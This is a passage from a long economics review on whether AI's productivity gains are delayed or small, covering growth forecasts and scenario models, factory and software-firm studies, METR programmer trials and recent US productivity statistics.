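National statistics may take a decade or more to settle the question, but the two views also imply different patterns in individual firms. If the benefits are late, a firm's gains from AI should grow the longer it uses the technology, as large firms' gains from computers did over five to seven years. If the benefits are small, the gains should level off soon after the staff learn the tool.

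Researchers could test this by comparing two similar insurers that use the same AI models in 2026, one of which adopted AI in 2023 and the other in 2025. This is a better test than following one firm over time, because the AI improves over that time too. If the earlier adopter performs better, the reason would be what it had learned and reorganized, or that it had always been the better firm. Researchers can partly check for the second by comparing the insurers' performance before either used AI.

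If large gains are on the way, firms should also be spending heavily on reorganization. A company that only buys subscriptions is not making the changes that could bring larger gains later, so its small gain in 2026 is probably close to all it will get from the tools it has. Researchers can look for training budgets, redesigned jobs and time managers spend on reorganization. Finding none of these would count strongly against the delay view, though finding them would not prove it right, since firms also reorganize around technologies that disappoint.

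Finally, if AI's benefits come mainly from reorganization, early adopters should pull ahead of similar competitors, who would need years to copy the changes. If the benefits come mainly from the software, rivals can catch up by buying the same subscription, and the gap should stay small. Early adopters may fall behind at first, while they pay for the changes, so supporters of the delay view also need to say when the gap should open. Judging by firms' experience with computers, it should open within about seven years, or by 2030 for firms that adopted generative AI in 2023.

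## The case that AI will shorten the delay

Electrification took decades partly because people had to build so much around the motor. People who expect AI's benefits soon think that much of the equivalent work is already finished, and that AI can do a good part of the rest.

AI assistants run on phones and computers that people already own, and more than a billion people use AI four years after the release of ChatGPT. By comparison, electric light took about twenty years to reach 3% of American homes. Businesses have been slower to take up AI, which matters because, as Korinek says in Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), AI that "can do amazing things" has no economic impact if nobody uses it. Korinek and colleagues cite a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of US firms, employing 32% of workers, used AI in late 2025.

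AI can also make its own adoption cheaper. An insurer with an old claims system is in much the same position as the owner of the steam-powered mill. Suppose the old system costs $100 a year to run for each customer. A new one designed around AI would cost $80, plus $30 to recover the cost of switching, so the insurer keeps the old one. If AI agents write the new software, transfer the records and draft the new procedures for half the price, the $30 falls to $15 and the total to $95, so the insurer gains by switching at once. Electric motors could not design the factories that used them, so AI differs from earlier technologies in this respect.

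Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, claims teams that redesign their work around AI could produce up to ten times as much, according to IBTimes UK's *Box CEO Aaron Levie Warns AI Could Create 10X Productivity Gap* (2026). Box sells software to such teams, and Levie was describing what is possible, not what a typical team has achieved. The gain also depends on redesigning work, which has usually been slow.

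### Who expects fast growth

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, says AI could raise economic growth to roughly 10% to 15% a year. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that growth could reach 30% a year or more within a decade. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas, who cite all three, interpret this as growth of 100% a year and note that Elon Musk endorsed Douglas's post. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) reports that published forecasts of what AI will add to annual growth range from 0.1% to 30%. The economist Tom Cunningham, who collected many of these forecasts, divides the forecasters into AI insiders and "Economists and Institutionalists", according to Asterisk's *Why can’t technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026).

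Amodei, Douglas and Musk own or work for companies that can raise more money if investors believe such forecasts. Moll and Imas mention motivated reasoning as a possible cause of the high numbers, but mainly suspect that insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings. Someone at a laboratory where AI writes most of the code could easily overestimate how much has changed at a hospital.

The philosopher William MacAskill and two others have bet $60,000 of their own money, against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho, that US real GDP per head will grow by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033 (*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth*, 2026). Growth counts only from the previous peak, so a rebound from a deep recession would not win the bet. MacAskill's side breaks even if the chance is 20%, so its members need not think such growth likely. They may want a somewhat higher chance than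 that before betting, because money would matter less to them in a much richer world.

### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues built a model that translates beliefs about AI into growth rates. The inputs in the first three rows of the table below correspond to terms in Acemoglu's formula and drive most of the growth. The paper assumes values for these inputs in 2030 under three scenarios, but doesn't give the likelihood of each scenario.

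| | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks AI affects | – | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | – | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain from each use | – | 35% | 57% | over 100% |
| GDP compared with no AI | – | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the year to 2030 | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Pay in cognitive occupations compared with no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
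| Pay in other occupations compared with no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of the economy's work that involves AI, which is 1.4% in mid-2026 and 4%, 12% or 30% in 2030, depending on the scenario. To reach 30%, the extreme scenario, it would have to double about every nine or ten months for three and a half years. Electric motors took twenty years to grow from a small share to about half of the machine-driving capacity in American factories.

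GDP rises more than TFP in each scenario because firms add equipment to do the automated work. In the substantial scenario, TFP is 3.1% higher than it would be without AI and the capital stock is 13.8% larger. Capital has a weight of about 0.4 in growth accounting, so the extra equipment adds roughly 5.5 percentage points to GDP, while higher unemployment lowers it slightly. Nearly all of the difference between the scenarios comes after 2027, so the national figures for 2026 can't rule any of them out.

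Even very fast growth could leave most workers waiting for a benefit. In the extreme scenario, GDP is almost a third larger than without AI, but total labor income is only 0.5% higher. Capital is scarce while firms are still building it, so its owners collect nearly all the gain, much as they did during Engels' pause. If firms could add as much capital as they wanted at today's rate of return, the average wage would be 30% rather than 10% higher than without AI.

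Faster research has little effect in the model, although it is the main argument for the most extreme forecasts. An economy that is a third larger pays for a third more research, but new ideas get harder to find, so the stock of ideas would end up only about 10% larger, and most of that increase would come after 2030. The model doesn't separately account for better AI speeding up the development of still better AI. Any such effect would have to be included in the productivity gains that Korinek and colleagues assume.

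Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, a guide to the model, says the extreme scenario would probably require AI that improves itself. Some economists who reviewed the model thought it might underestimate how much AI could speed up technological progress, while others thought the extreme scenario was better read as a thought experiment. Epoch AI, a research group, built a different model and reported in *AI and explosive growth redux* that growth could exceed 20% a year once AI had automated only 30% of tasks. Both models give double-digit growth when AI does about 30% of the work, so the more important question is how quickly AI is adopted.

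### Moll and Imas's reply

Moll and Imas believe that AI's capabilities are already exploding and will continue to. But they expect "long and variable lags", Milton Friedman's phrase about monetary policy, before this affects GDP. They consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4% to 5% as a more reasonable baseline, though not as a forecast. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines*, thinks AI has begun to raise productivity, but calls the signs small and debatable.

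Others also expect rapid technical progress to have a limited effect on growth. Marginal Revolution's *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) describes a large survey of economists and AI experts. When asked to assume extremely rapid AI progress by 2030, respondents predicted annual growth of 3.5% by 2050, compared with 2.4% in 2025.

Moll and Imas recommend deciding how rich a country will be in 15 years before choosing a growth rate. If income multiplies by R over T years, annual growth is

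R^(1/T) − 1

Doubling income in 15 years requires growth of 4.7% a year, and a tenfold increase requires 16.6%. Another 15 years at 16.6% would make the country a hundred times as rich as it is today. If growth starts slowly, it must be faster later to reach the same target. If growth stays at 2% for the first five years, doubling income by year 15 requires 6.1% a year for the remaining ten.

This arithmetic shows how much a forecast of double-digit growth implies, but does not rule out such growth. American income per person has risen roughly twentyfold since the 1870s, which few people at the time would have believed.

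Moll and Imas agree that standard growth theory allows an explosion. Normally, a firm that doubles its machines but not its workers gets less than twice the output, so growth from investment alone fades. If machines do all the work, this limit disappears. Suppose $100 of machines produces $50 of output a year, and the owners reinvest 30% of it. The owners buy $15 of new machines while $5 of the old ones wear out, so the machines and their output both grow by 10% every year. But if $100 of machines produces only $29, about the present US ratio in Korinek and colleagues' model, growth is below 4%. Explosive growth therefore requires both automation and machines that produce much more per dollar.

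### Five assumptions

According to Moll and Imas, double-digit growth requires five assumptions to all hold at once, beginning with fast automation across the whole economy. They warn against thinking of AI as a million extra workers. A million people could write reports, lay bricks and look after patients, but the AI in Korinek and colleagues' model affects only cognitive work. Rapid progress in robotics, which the model leaves out, would weaken this objection.

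People must also keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, because each product's growth counts toward GDP in proportion to its share of spending. Suppose half of all spending goes to automated products whose output grows by 30% a year, while everything else grows by 2%. The economy then grows by 16%. If the automated products become so cheap that they make up only a tenth of spending, growth falls to 4.8%, even though their output is still growing by 30%. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas expects spending to shift toward a "relational sector" of goods and services that people value partly because of who provides them, such as handmade furniture. The economist Philip Trammell argues that people could become vastly more prosperous without an explosion in GDP, or the reverse, so slow growth in the statistics would not prove that AI had done little for them.

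Someone also has to buy the output, and firms have to invest to produce it. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that mass automation would undermine itself because the workers who lose their wages are also the customers. But the lost income would go to the owners of AI, who could spend or invest it. A shortage of buyers therefore seems more likely to cause a slump during the transition than to limit growth permanently.

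Moll and Imas also assume that AI-driven cyberattacks will not destroy a great deal of economic value. If attacks cost 2% of GDP every year, output would be 2% lower but would grow as fast as before. Attacks would hold growth down for long only if the damage kept increasing or firms became afraid to let AI act on its own.

Moll and Imas's remaining assumption is that AI automates research and development so thoroughly that technology improves explosively. This may not be strictly necessary, since the extreme scenario reaches 15% growth with almost no contribution from general research. But that scenario probably depends on AI improving itself, which is a narrower version of the same assumption. The assumptions of fast automation and continued spending on its products are harder to drop, and these are the strongest parts of their case.

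### What AI can hurry

In an October 2024 essay, Amodei proposed asking how much greater intelligence helps with a particular task, and how soon. The question also applies to the work that delays AI's benefits. Intelligence helps a great deal with writing software, converting old records and designing new procedures, and AI agents can work on many of these tasks at once. If most of a firm's delay comes from such work, AI could cut it from years to months.

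AI helps less when people have to change their habits, as they had to with MacroMed's new machines. AI could write a training course overnight, but an insurer's 5,000 claims handlers would still have to learn the new routine, and managers would have to agree on whose department to close. A new insurer with twenty employees and many AI agents could avoid this problem, but it would still need a license, financial reserves and customers.

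Medical research shows the limits most clearly. Moderna settled the design of its Covid vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. Trials and manufacturing took most of the time until US regulators authorized it that December. Even that was unusually fast, because governments paid for production in advance and the virus was common enough for trials to produce results quickly. A trial testing whether a drug prevents heart attacks over five years has to follow patients for five years, however well researchers designed the drug.

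AI can still increase the number of treatments that come out of the trials. If the share of drugs that pass their trials rose from one in ten to three in ten because of AI, the same number of trials would produce three times as many treatments. Research done in 2027 would make little difference to patients in 2030 but could benefit patients in 2035 enormously.

Construction has similar limits. AI can draft the plans and permit applications for a power station, but crews still have to pour the concrete and string the cables. Anthropic expects faster design and permitting to increase demand for construction workers and raise their pay. In the extreme scenario, wages outside cognitive occupations rise 34%, a sign of how scarce physical labor would become.

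Korinek and colleagues assume that capital expands fairly quickly, partly because companies can build computing capacity in a year or two. When they make the supply of capital a third as responsive, the extreme scenario raises GDP by 21% instead of 32% and lowers the average wage by 9%, both relative to a world without AI. A long wait for buildings and power could therefore reduce the gains and delay workers' share of them.

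AI can even make regulation slower by speeding up other work. If an agency has enough staff to review 100 medical devices a year and AI helps companies submit 1,000, the queue will grow. The agency could also use AI for its reviews, but officials or legislators would first have to allow it. Conversable Economist lists political change among the factors that could limit AI's effect on growth.

Trust takes time to earn, and rapid progress may make that harder. A hospital might want two years of results before it lets an AI system read scans without a radiologist. If the developer replaces the model every six months, no current model will have a two-year record. The hospital must then decide whether good results from an older version are enough, or keep paying a radiologist to check every scan.

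## What happens inside firms that adopt AI

American factories that adopted AI before chatbots existed tended to become less productive at first. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this in *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, using two Census Bureau surveys covering 2017 and 2021. The factories used AI to inspect parts with cameras, predict when machines would fail and forecast sales. About 23% of plants used such AI in 2021.

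Generative AI has mostly brought gains in the firms researchers have studied. But the gains are smaller for finished products than for single tasks, and most executives still see none.

### The dip in American factories

McElheran and colleagues estimated the early loss in three ways. Each figure below is the change in TFP associated with one standard deviation more AI use. A standard deviation measures how much plants typically differ from the average.

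| Comparison | Data | Change in TFP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Similar plants that used more or less AI | about 28,500 plants, 2021 | −1.3% |
| The same firms before and after adopting AI | about 55,000 firms, 2012 and 2017 | about −2% |
| Plants that used AI because they had the expertise | about 28,500 plants, 2021 | −44% |

Plants that used more AI looked more productive until the researchers adjusted for size and industry. Among plants that were also similar in management, IT, staff education and equipment, those that used more AI were 1.3% less productive. Comparing each firm with its own past removes the effect of lasting differences between firms that surveys don't record, but it requires assuming that almost no manufacturers used AI in 2012.

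The 44% estimate relies on a factor that affects AI use but should not affect productivity in any other way. That factor is whether plant managers said that a lack of AI expertise held them back, as about 12% did. The other plants used slightly more AI (0.083 standard deviations) and produced about 6% less per worker. If the extra AI caused all of that difference, raising AI use by a full standard deviation would cut output per worker by more than half. After allowing for equipment, the loss is 44%.

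This calculation multiplies a small difference, and any error in it, by about twelve. For example, managers who complain about missing AI expertise may be better informed and therefore run better plants. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in workshops that make small custom orders and in firms with a single plant. In these groups, having the expertise was not associated with more AI use or with lower productivity. If better-informed managers explained the original difference, productivity should have differed in these groups too, so the check is reassuring.

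Even if the estimated 44% loss is correct, it applies to only about 3% of plants, those that adopted AI because the expertise happened to be available. These plants were much less likely than average to have digitized their information, so their AI probably had poor data to learn from. A loss of 1% to 2% is a better guide to the typical plant, though errors in measuring AI use probably make those estimates too small.

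Plants at least 25 years old suffered most of the loss, and younger plants showed no clear loss. Older plants often depend on routines that took years to develop. At one car factory described in earlier research, workers wrote problems on whiteboards, and managers used the notes to improve production. When older plants adopted AI, they tended to drop such routines. Fewer frontline workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues attribute roughly half of the older plants' loss to these changes, although they estimated one third in their April 2025 draft.

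### A real dip and a measured one

A factory can appear less productive than it is while some of its staff design a better production line, because the accounts don't count that work as output. But if its new AI keeps stopping the line by mistaking good parts for defective ones, the lost output is a real adjustment cost.

Lower productivity and profits don't distinguish a real loss from an investment missing from the accounts, because accountants would treat the cost of designing the production line as an expense. McElheran and colleagues therefore looked at other changes. Factories that adopted AI accumulated more half-finished goods, bought more robots and employed fewer people. Half-finished goods pile up when one stage of production gets out of step with the next, which is hard to explain by missing entries in the accounts. A factory that drops useful routines also suffers a real loss.

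This evidence doesn't show how much of the dip was real. It comes from the same method as the 44%, so the direction of each change is more reliable than its size. A factory can also have both kinds of dip at once, if its engineers learn from each false alarm how to set the cameras. Still, firms may never have produced some of what the J-curve method counts as hidden output.

### A small recovery among the survivors

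Manufacturers that used AI by 2017 and were still in business in 2021 grew faster over those four years than other manufacturers. One standard deviation more AI use was associated with 0.8% more growth in employment over the period, 0.5% more in sales and 0.3% more in sales per worker. Young firms gained more. The estimates imply an extra 2% in sales per worker for a one-year-old firm, but only 0.3% for a 25-year-old firm.

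The same group of firms had lost about 2% of their productivity by 2017, so an extra 0.3% by 2021 would make up only about a sixth of the loss. This comparison is rough because the earlier figure adjusts for equipment and the later one does not. Still, the evidence from these factories is much stronger for the downward part of the J-curve than for the upward part.

Counting only the factories that survive also makes the gains from AI look larger than they are. Suppose ten identical factories adopt AI, two close, and the other eight each increase their output by 5%. The survivors' average growth is 5%, but the ten together now produce 16% less. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates of the later gains are less well supported than those of the losses, and probably too high. They also could not tell when, or whether, the average factory's gains exceeded its losses.

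### What executives report

Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives in the US, the UK, Germany and Australia. Nine in ten reported that AI had had no effect on productivity or jobs, although 69% of their firms used it. The executives themselves used AI for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. Even if AI doubled what someone achieved in those hours, they would get less than 4% more done in a 40-hour week.

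The same executives expect AI to raise labor productivity by 1.4% over the next three years. That is twice Acemoglu's highest estimate for TFP growth over ten years, though labor productivity, unlike TFP, also includes the effect of new equipment. They expect output to rise by 0.8% and employment to fall by 0.7%, so about half of the gain would come from employing fewer people. Employees expect AI to increase employment at their firms by 0.5%.

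Executives may also see gains that do not show up in their revenue. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed almost 750 US financial executives between November 2025 and January 2026. They asked how much AI had raised output per worker, and separately how much it had changed revenue and employment. If an executive says that AI raised revenue by 1% and cut staff by 0.5%, the implied productivity gain is about 1.5%, whatever the executive's answer to the direct question.

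| | Gain that executives perceived | Gain implied by revenue and employment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| 2026 (expected) | 3.0% | 1.8% |

Baslandze and colleagues think revenue is probably lagging behind real improvements. They note that the implied gain for 2026 is about the same as the perceived gain for 2025, which is what we would expect if revenue took a year to catch up. But the 2026 figures are forecasts by the same executives. Alternatively, a firm might use the time it saves to improve its service without charging more, so customers would benefit but revenue would never catch up. Or the executives may overestimate what AI does for them.

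At least half of the executives perceived no gain in 2025, so the 1.8% average reflects large gains at a minority of firms. This makes the survey easier to reconcile with Yotzov and colleagues' survey, in which an even larger majority saw no effect.

### More code, but not much more software

Programming is the best place to look for early gains, because AI is good at it and computers record each step. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) reports on trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, in which programmers with an early AI assistant completed 26% more tasks. The companies chose at random who got the assistant, so the difference can't be due to better programmers choosing to use AI. The trials included 4,867 programmers, but their output varied so much that the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 46%.

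The tools have since developed from assistants that suggest the next line into agents that write whole features. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied both at 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. They had records of about 300 million events, such as code changes, completed assignments and meetings, from a company that sells software for tracking engineering teams. Firms adopted AI at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare adopters with firms that had not yet adopted it.

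After firms adopted agents, their programmers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that a colleague usually reviews before they take effect. But the number of assignments and projects the firms completed did not clearly increase, and the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. Chen and Stratton also found no sign that the assignments had become bigger, based on a model that predicts how long each should take.

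The extra code got stuck in review. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. If a team's reviewers can check 110 changes a week, doubling the number it writes from 100 to 200 raises output by only 10%. Firms did not cut their total staff in response, and the data rule out a drop of more than 2.9% due to agents.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found the same narrowing among more than 100,000 programmers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each programmer who adopted AI with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when fewer people used such tools. The table compares programmers' activity using all the AI tools with what it would have been without them.

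| Activity | Level with AI (1 = without AI) |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (published versions) | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% and releases by only 30%. The figure for releases covers a much smaller group, because most programmers had published none in the weeks before they adopted AI. The study also includes only public code, and programmers may choose to adopt AI when they are about to get busier anyway. But neither problem obviously explains why the effect shrinks at almost every stage.

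Demirer and colleagues summarize the narrowing with an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of human effort at the next stage. If s is the share of costs that AI automates and σ is the elasticity, then even unlimited free code can multiply output by no more than

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, this is the same as the earlier bottleneck formula, and automating half of the costs could at most double output. With an elasticity of 0.25, it could raise output by at most 26%. On this estimate, review and the other human stages limit software output more than the earlier formula suggests.

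New software may also be short of users. Demirer and colleagues counted new products in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's app stores. The number of new apps has risen since mid-2025, sharply in some stores, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not increased in any of the four. Either many of the additional apps are poor or people take time to find good ones. The study doesn't cover software that firms write for their own use, where finding customers is less of a problem.

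### A company that doubled its code changes

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracked 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The average developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, so the company reached its target after ten months.

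AI probably caused only part of the increase. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, allowing for changes that affected everyone at the company in the same month, their main estimate was a rise of 46%. Two stricter methods gave average effects of 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero, though the researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The company paid for unlimited access to AI tools, so the researchers regard its results as an upper bound rather than an industry average.

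The developers do not seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the typical pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Longer hours explain at most a fifth of the gain. But AI raised output by 44% in sections of the code the company had started since 2022, and by only about 12% (not clearly different from zero) in older ones. As in the factories, AI worked better where there was less already in place for it to fit in with.

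This company got its extra code through review partly by having people check less of it. The number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share of changes on which human reviewers left written comments also fell, from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers reversed did not rise, which is encouraging, but that measure misses problems nobody has noticed.

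These results are compatible with those of Chen and Stratton, who counted finished assignments rather than pull requests. A firm can double its code changes and still deliver about as many features as before. He et al. had no data on finished assignments, and they warn that their figures do not measure the value of the extra code. The percentages also differ because Chen and Stratton averaged over everyone at firms that had bought AI tools, including people who rarely used them, whereas Demirer et al. studied people who had chosen to use them.

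### Feeling faster and being faster

Programmers are poor judges of how much AI helps them. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, ran the experiment that Frey cites. Experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had saved them roughly 20% of their time.

METR (2026) published results in February from a second trial, begun in August 2025, in which it again chose at random which tasks programmers could do with AI. Ten programmers from the first trial now took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Both estimates are uncertain enough that the true effect could be zero. They probably understate the time AI saves, because many people no longer wanted to work without it. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers held back some tasks to avoid having to do them without AI. One avoided tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without, so the results left out some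 of the tasks where AI helps most.

METR decided to redesign the experiment and has since tried a different method. Its *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot from late November in which everyone used AI and spent eight hours making the same program run faster. Some worked with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and others with its newer Fable 5. The people with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. The pilot doesn't show how fast either group would have been without AI, but it suggests that trials from 2025 are a poor guide to the tools of late 2026, at least for well-defined tasks like this one.

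AI can also speed up work by more than it raises the work's value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an elaborate data display in an hour instead of a week, when the project hardly needed one. Even the lower estimates may be too high. METR's staff, who knew about the earlier overestimates, reported smaller gains than any other group.

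AI companies may be getting the largest gains. Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as it had between 2021 and 2024. METR researcher Kwa (2026) estimates that this means its researchers achieve at least twice as much, assuming the code is as good as before. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-defined tasks. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the acceleration, and that estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check these figures well.

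Doubling the pace of research would be an enormous gain for any firm, so bottlenecks need not keep the benefits small. But it is far less than an eightfold increase, and few firms have staff who know as much about AI or have as much reason to reorganize around it.

### Late or small?

So far, the evidence best supports the skeptics' prediction that bottlenecks would absorb much of the gain from faster tasks. Chen and Stratton found this across hundreds of firms, and Demirer and colleagues found it with different data and a different method. But a bottleneck in code review could also delay the gain rather than eliminate it, since firms can change how they review code. If AI can do most of the checking safely, much of the missing output may appear once firms trust it to. The company that He and colleagues studied will have to slow down again if its unchecked changes turn out to contain expensive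 mistakes.

If the benefits are late, a firm's gains should also grow the longer it uses AI. The factories are weak evidence of this, since those that survived grew a little faster after their losses. At the software company, developers who used AI more gained more. But the average gain was 32% three months after a developer started, 27% after six months and 41% after nine, which is closer to a jump followed by a plateau than to steady growth. The gains from computers took five to seven years, so nine months of figures don't rule out later growth.

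The delay view also requires firms to be spending heavily on reorganization. The factories and the software company were clearly changing how they worked, but most firms seem to be doing much less. The median firm in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues had 118 employees and expected to invest $35,000 in AI in 2026, or roughly $300 per employee. That figure leaves out much of the time managers spend redesigning jobs, so firms could still be spending heavily on reorganization.

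It is too early to say whether firms that adopted generative AI first will pull ahead of their rivals. Among the factories, the early adopters that survived pulled ahead by only a fraction of a percent in four years. Young firms, which had fewer old routines to lose, gained more. If generative AI follows the same pattern, some of its benefits may come from new firms replacing old ones, and studies that follow only established companies would miss those benefits.

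## Is AI behind the recent rise in US productivity?

Few firms report large gains from AI, yet national productivity growth has picked up. US output per hour grew at an annual rate of 4.9% in the third quarter of 2026, the fastest since the third quarter of 2020, according to BLS. It has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, compared with 1.5% a year over the previous business cycle. Growth has roughly returned to its average since 1947, which is 2.2%, after an unusually weak period.

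BLS first put the third-quarter figure at 3.6%, then raised it almost entirely because BEA had found more output. The revision looks bigger than it is because an annual rate shows what would happen if the quarter's growth continued for a year. Output per hour rose by about 1.2% during the quarter, instead of the 0.9% BLS first estimated. The estimate of growth over the year also rose by 0.3 percentage points, from the 2.1% in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* to 2.4%. That increase is still almost a third of the difference between a weak 1.5% and a strong 2.5%. The figures also jump around from quarter to quarter, as Mutikani (2026) points out in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher*. Growth in the second quarter was only 2.1%.

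### The "harvest phase"

A revision also prompted the best-known claim that AI's benefits have arrived. In February 2026, BLS cut its estimate of the jobs that the US gained in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. The economy had kept growing, so each worker must have produced more than the earlier figures implied. Erik Brynjolfsson, one of the economists behind the J-curve, responded in the Financial Times, as Ma (2026) describes in *One of Stanford’s original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*. He estimated that US productivity had grown by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade. He wrote that the country was moving from an investment phase into a "harvest phase."

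The job revision accounts for only about a quarter of a percentage point of the 2.7% productivity growth, assuming hours were revised down in proportion to jobs. It removed about 400,000 jobs from roughly 160 million, or 0.25%.

Official revisions also changed the mind of Imas, an economist who shares Moll's doubt that AI will soon bring double-digit growth. He had written that the gains in experiments were not yet visible in national data, but in a March 2026 update to *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, he wrote that a large upward revision to the data now showed signs of those gains.

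Brynjolfsson cautioned that confirming the trend would take several more periods of sustained growth. Output per hour in the business sector then grew at annual rates of only 0.1% and 1.2% in the first two quarters of 2026, according to the San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* series as of August. The third quarter was much better, but one quarter is not enough to confirm the trend.

His claim also fits awkwardly with his own theory. According to the J-curve theory, the statistics overstate growth only once investment slows, and investment in computers was still growing very fast in the third quarter. Firms may well be earning returns on earlier projects while they start new ones. But if the theory applies to AI hardware, the statistics should still be understating the gains from it.

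### More equipment, or better use of it?

Carollo and colleagues doubt that AI explains the pickup because of its timing. The period covered by the 2.3% average that BLS reports begins three years before the release of ChatGPT. Carollo and colleagues still think AI will probably have large and lasting effects on productivity, with most of the transition yet to come.

Growth accounting gives a second argument. Li (2026), in *Productivity-Driven Growth Confronts Elevated Inflation*, compares the recent period with the computer boom and the slow years that followed:

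| Period | Growth in output per hour, per year | TFP growth, per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1996–2004 | 3.3% | 2.0% |
| 2005–2022 | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | 2.5% | 0.7% |

Growth in output per hour has risen by a percentage point since 2022, but TFP accounts for only 0.2 points of that. More than half of the increase came from additional equipment and more intensive use of workers and machines. During the computer boom, by contrast, TFP contributed most of the growth.

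Economists use "utilization" to mean how intensively firms use their workers and equipment. Suppose a print shop gets a rush of orders, and its staff run the presses all day instead of having their usual quiet spells. Output per hour rises even though the shop's methods haven't improved, and it falls again when the rush ends. The San Francisco Fed tries to remove this effect from TFP. It estimates that ordinary TFP grew by 1.1% over the year to the second quarter of 2026, but that higher utilization contributed about 1.5 percentage points, so adjusted TFP fell by 0.4%.

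Frey used an earlier reading of the adjusted measure to argue that AI had achieved little. He contrasted its 0.2% growth over a year with headline productivity growth, which ran at an annual rate of 1.8% in the fourth quarter of 2025. This exaggerates the gap because he compared a full year with a single quarter. He also seems to have compared TFP with output per hour, which rises whenever firms buy more equipment.

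Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, reached a similar conclusion from his own calculations. He told the Chinese news outlet Yicai that productivity growth in 2024 and 2025 had not come from TFP, and that TFP had fallen in 2026, meaning that the same workers with the same equipment were producing less (Feng, 2026, *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, "Has AI Really Raised Productivity?").

These TFP figures are good evidence that AI has not yet produced a boom, but weaker evidence that it has had no effect. In the San Francisco Fed's series, adjusted TFP fell at an annual rate of more than 2% in both of the first two quarters of 2026. Firms don't lose know-how that quickly, so part of the fall is probably measurement error. Unrecorded investment could also explain some of it. If staff work harder because they are redesigning procedures as well as serving customers, utilization rises but measured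 output doesn't, so adjusted TFP falls. Mihov also spoke in July, before the strong third quarter.

Weak TFP early in a boom has a precedent. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the chance that the economy has entered a lasting period of fast growth. With data up to the end of 2025, the chance was 57% based on output per hour and 21% based on TFP. The researchers also ran the model with data only up to 1997, when the computer boom was already under way. The results were again inconclusive, and the chance was again higher based on output per hour. But the comparison can't show how often such mixed results occur without a boom, because the researchers chose a period when there was one.

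### Furman's middle estimate

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who once chaired the White House Council of Economic Advisers, takes a position between Brynjolfsson and Mihov. He told Yicai that AI may have added about 0.5 percentage points to productivity in total since 2019. He calculates that output per hour grew by 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% in total. AI would therefore account for about a thirtieth of the growth, and about an eighth of the growth beyond what the earlier rate of 1.5% a year would have produced.

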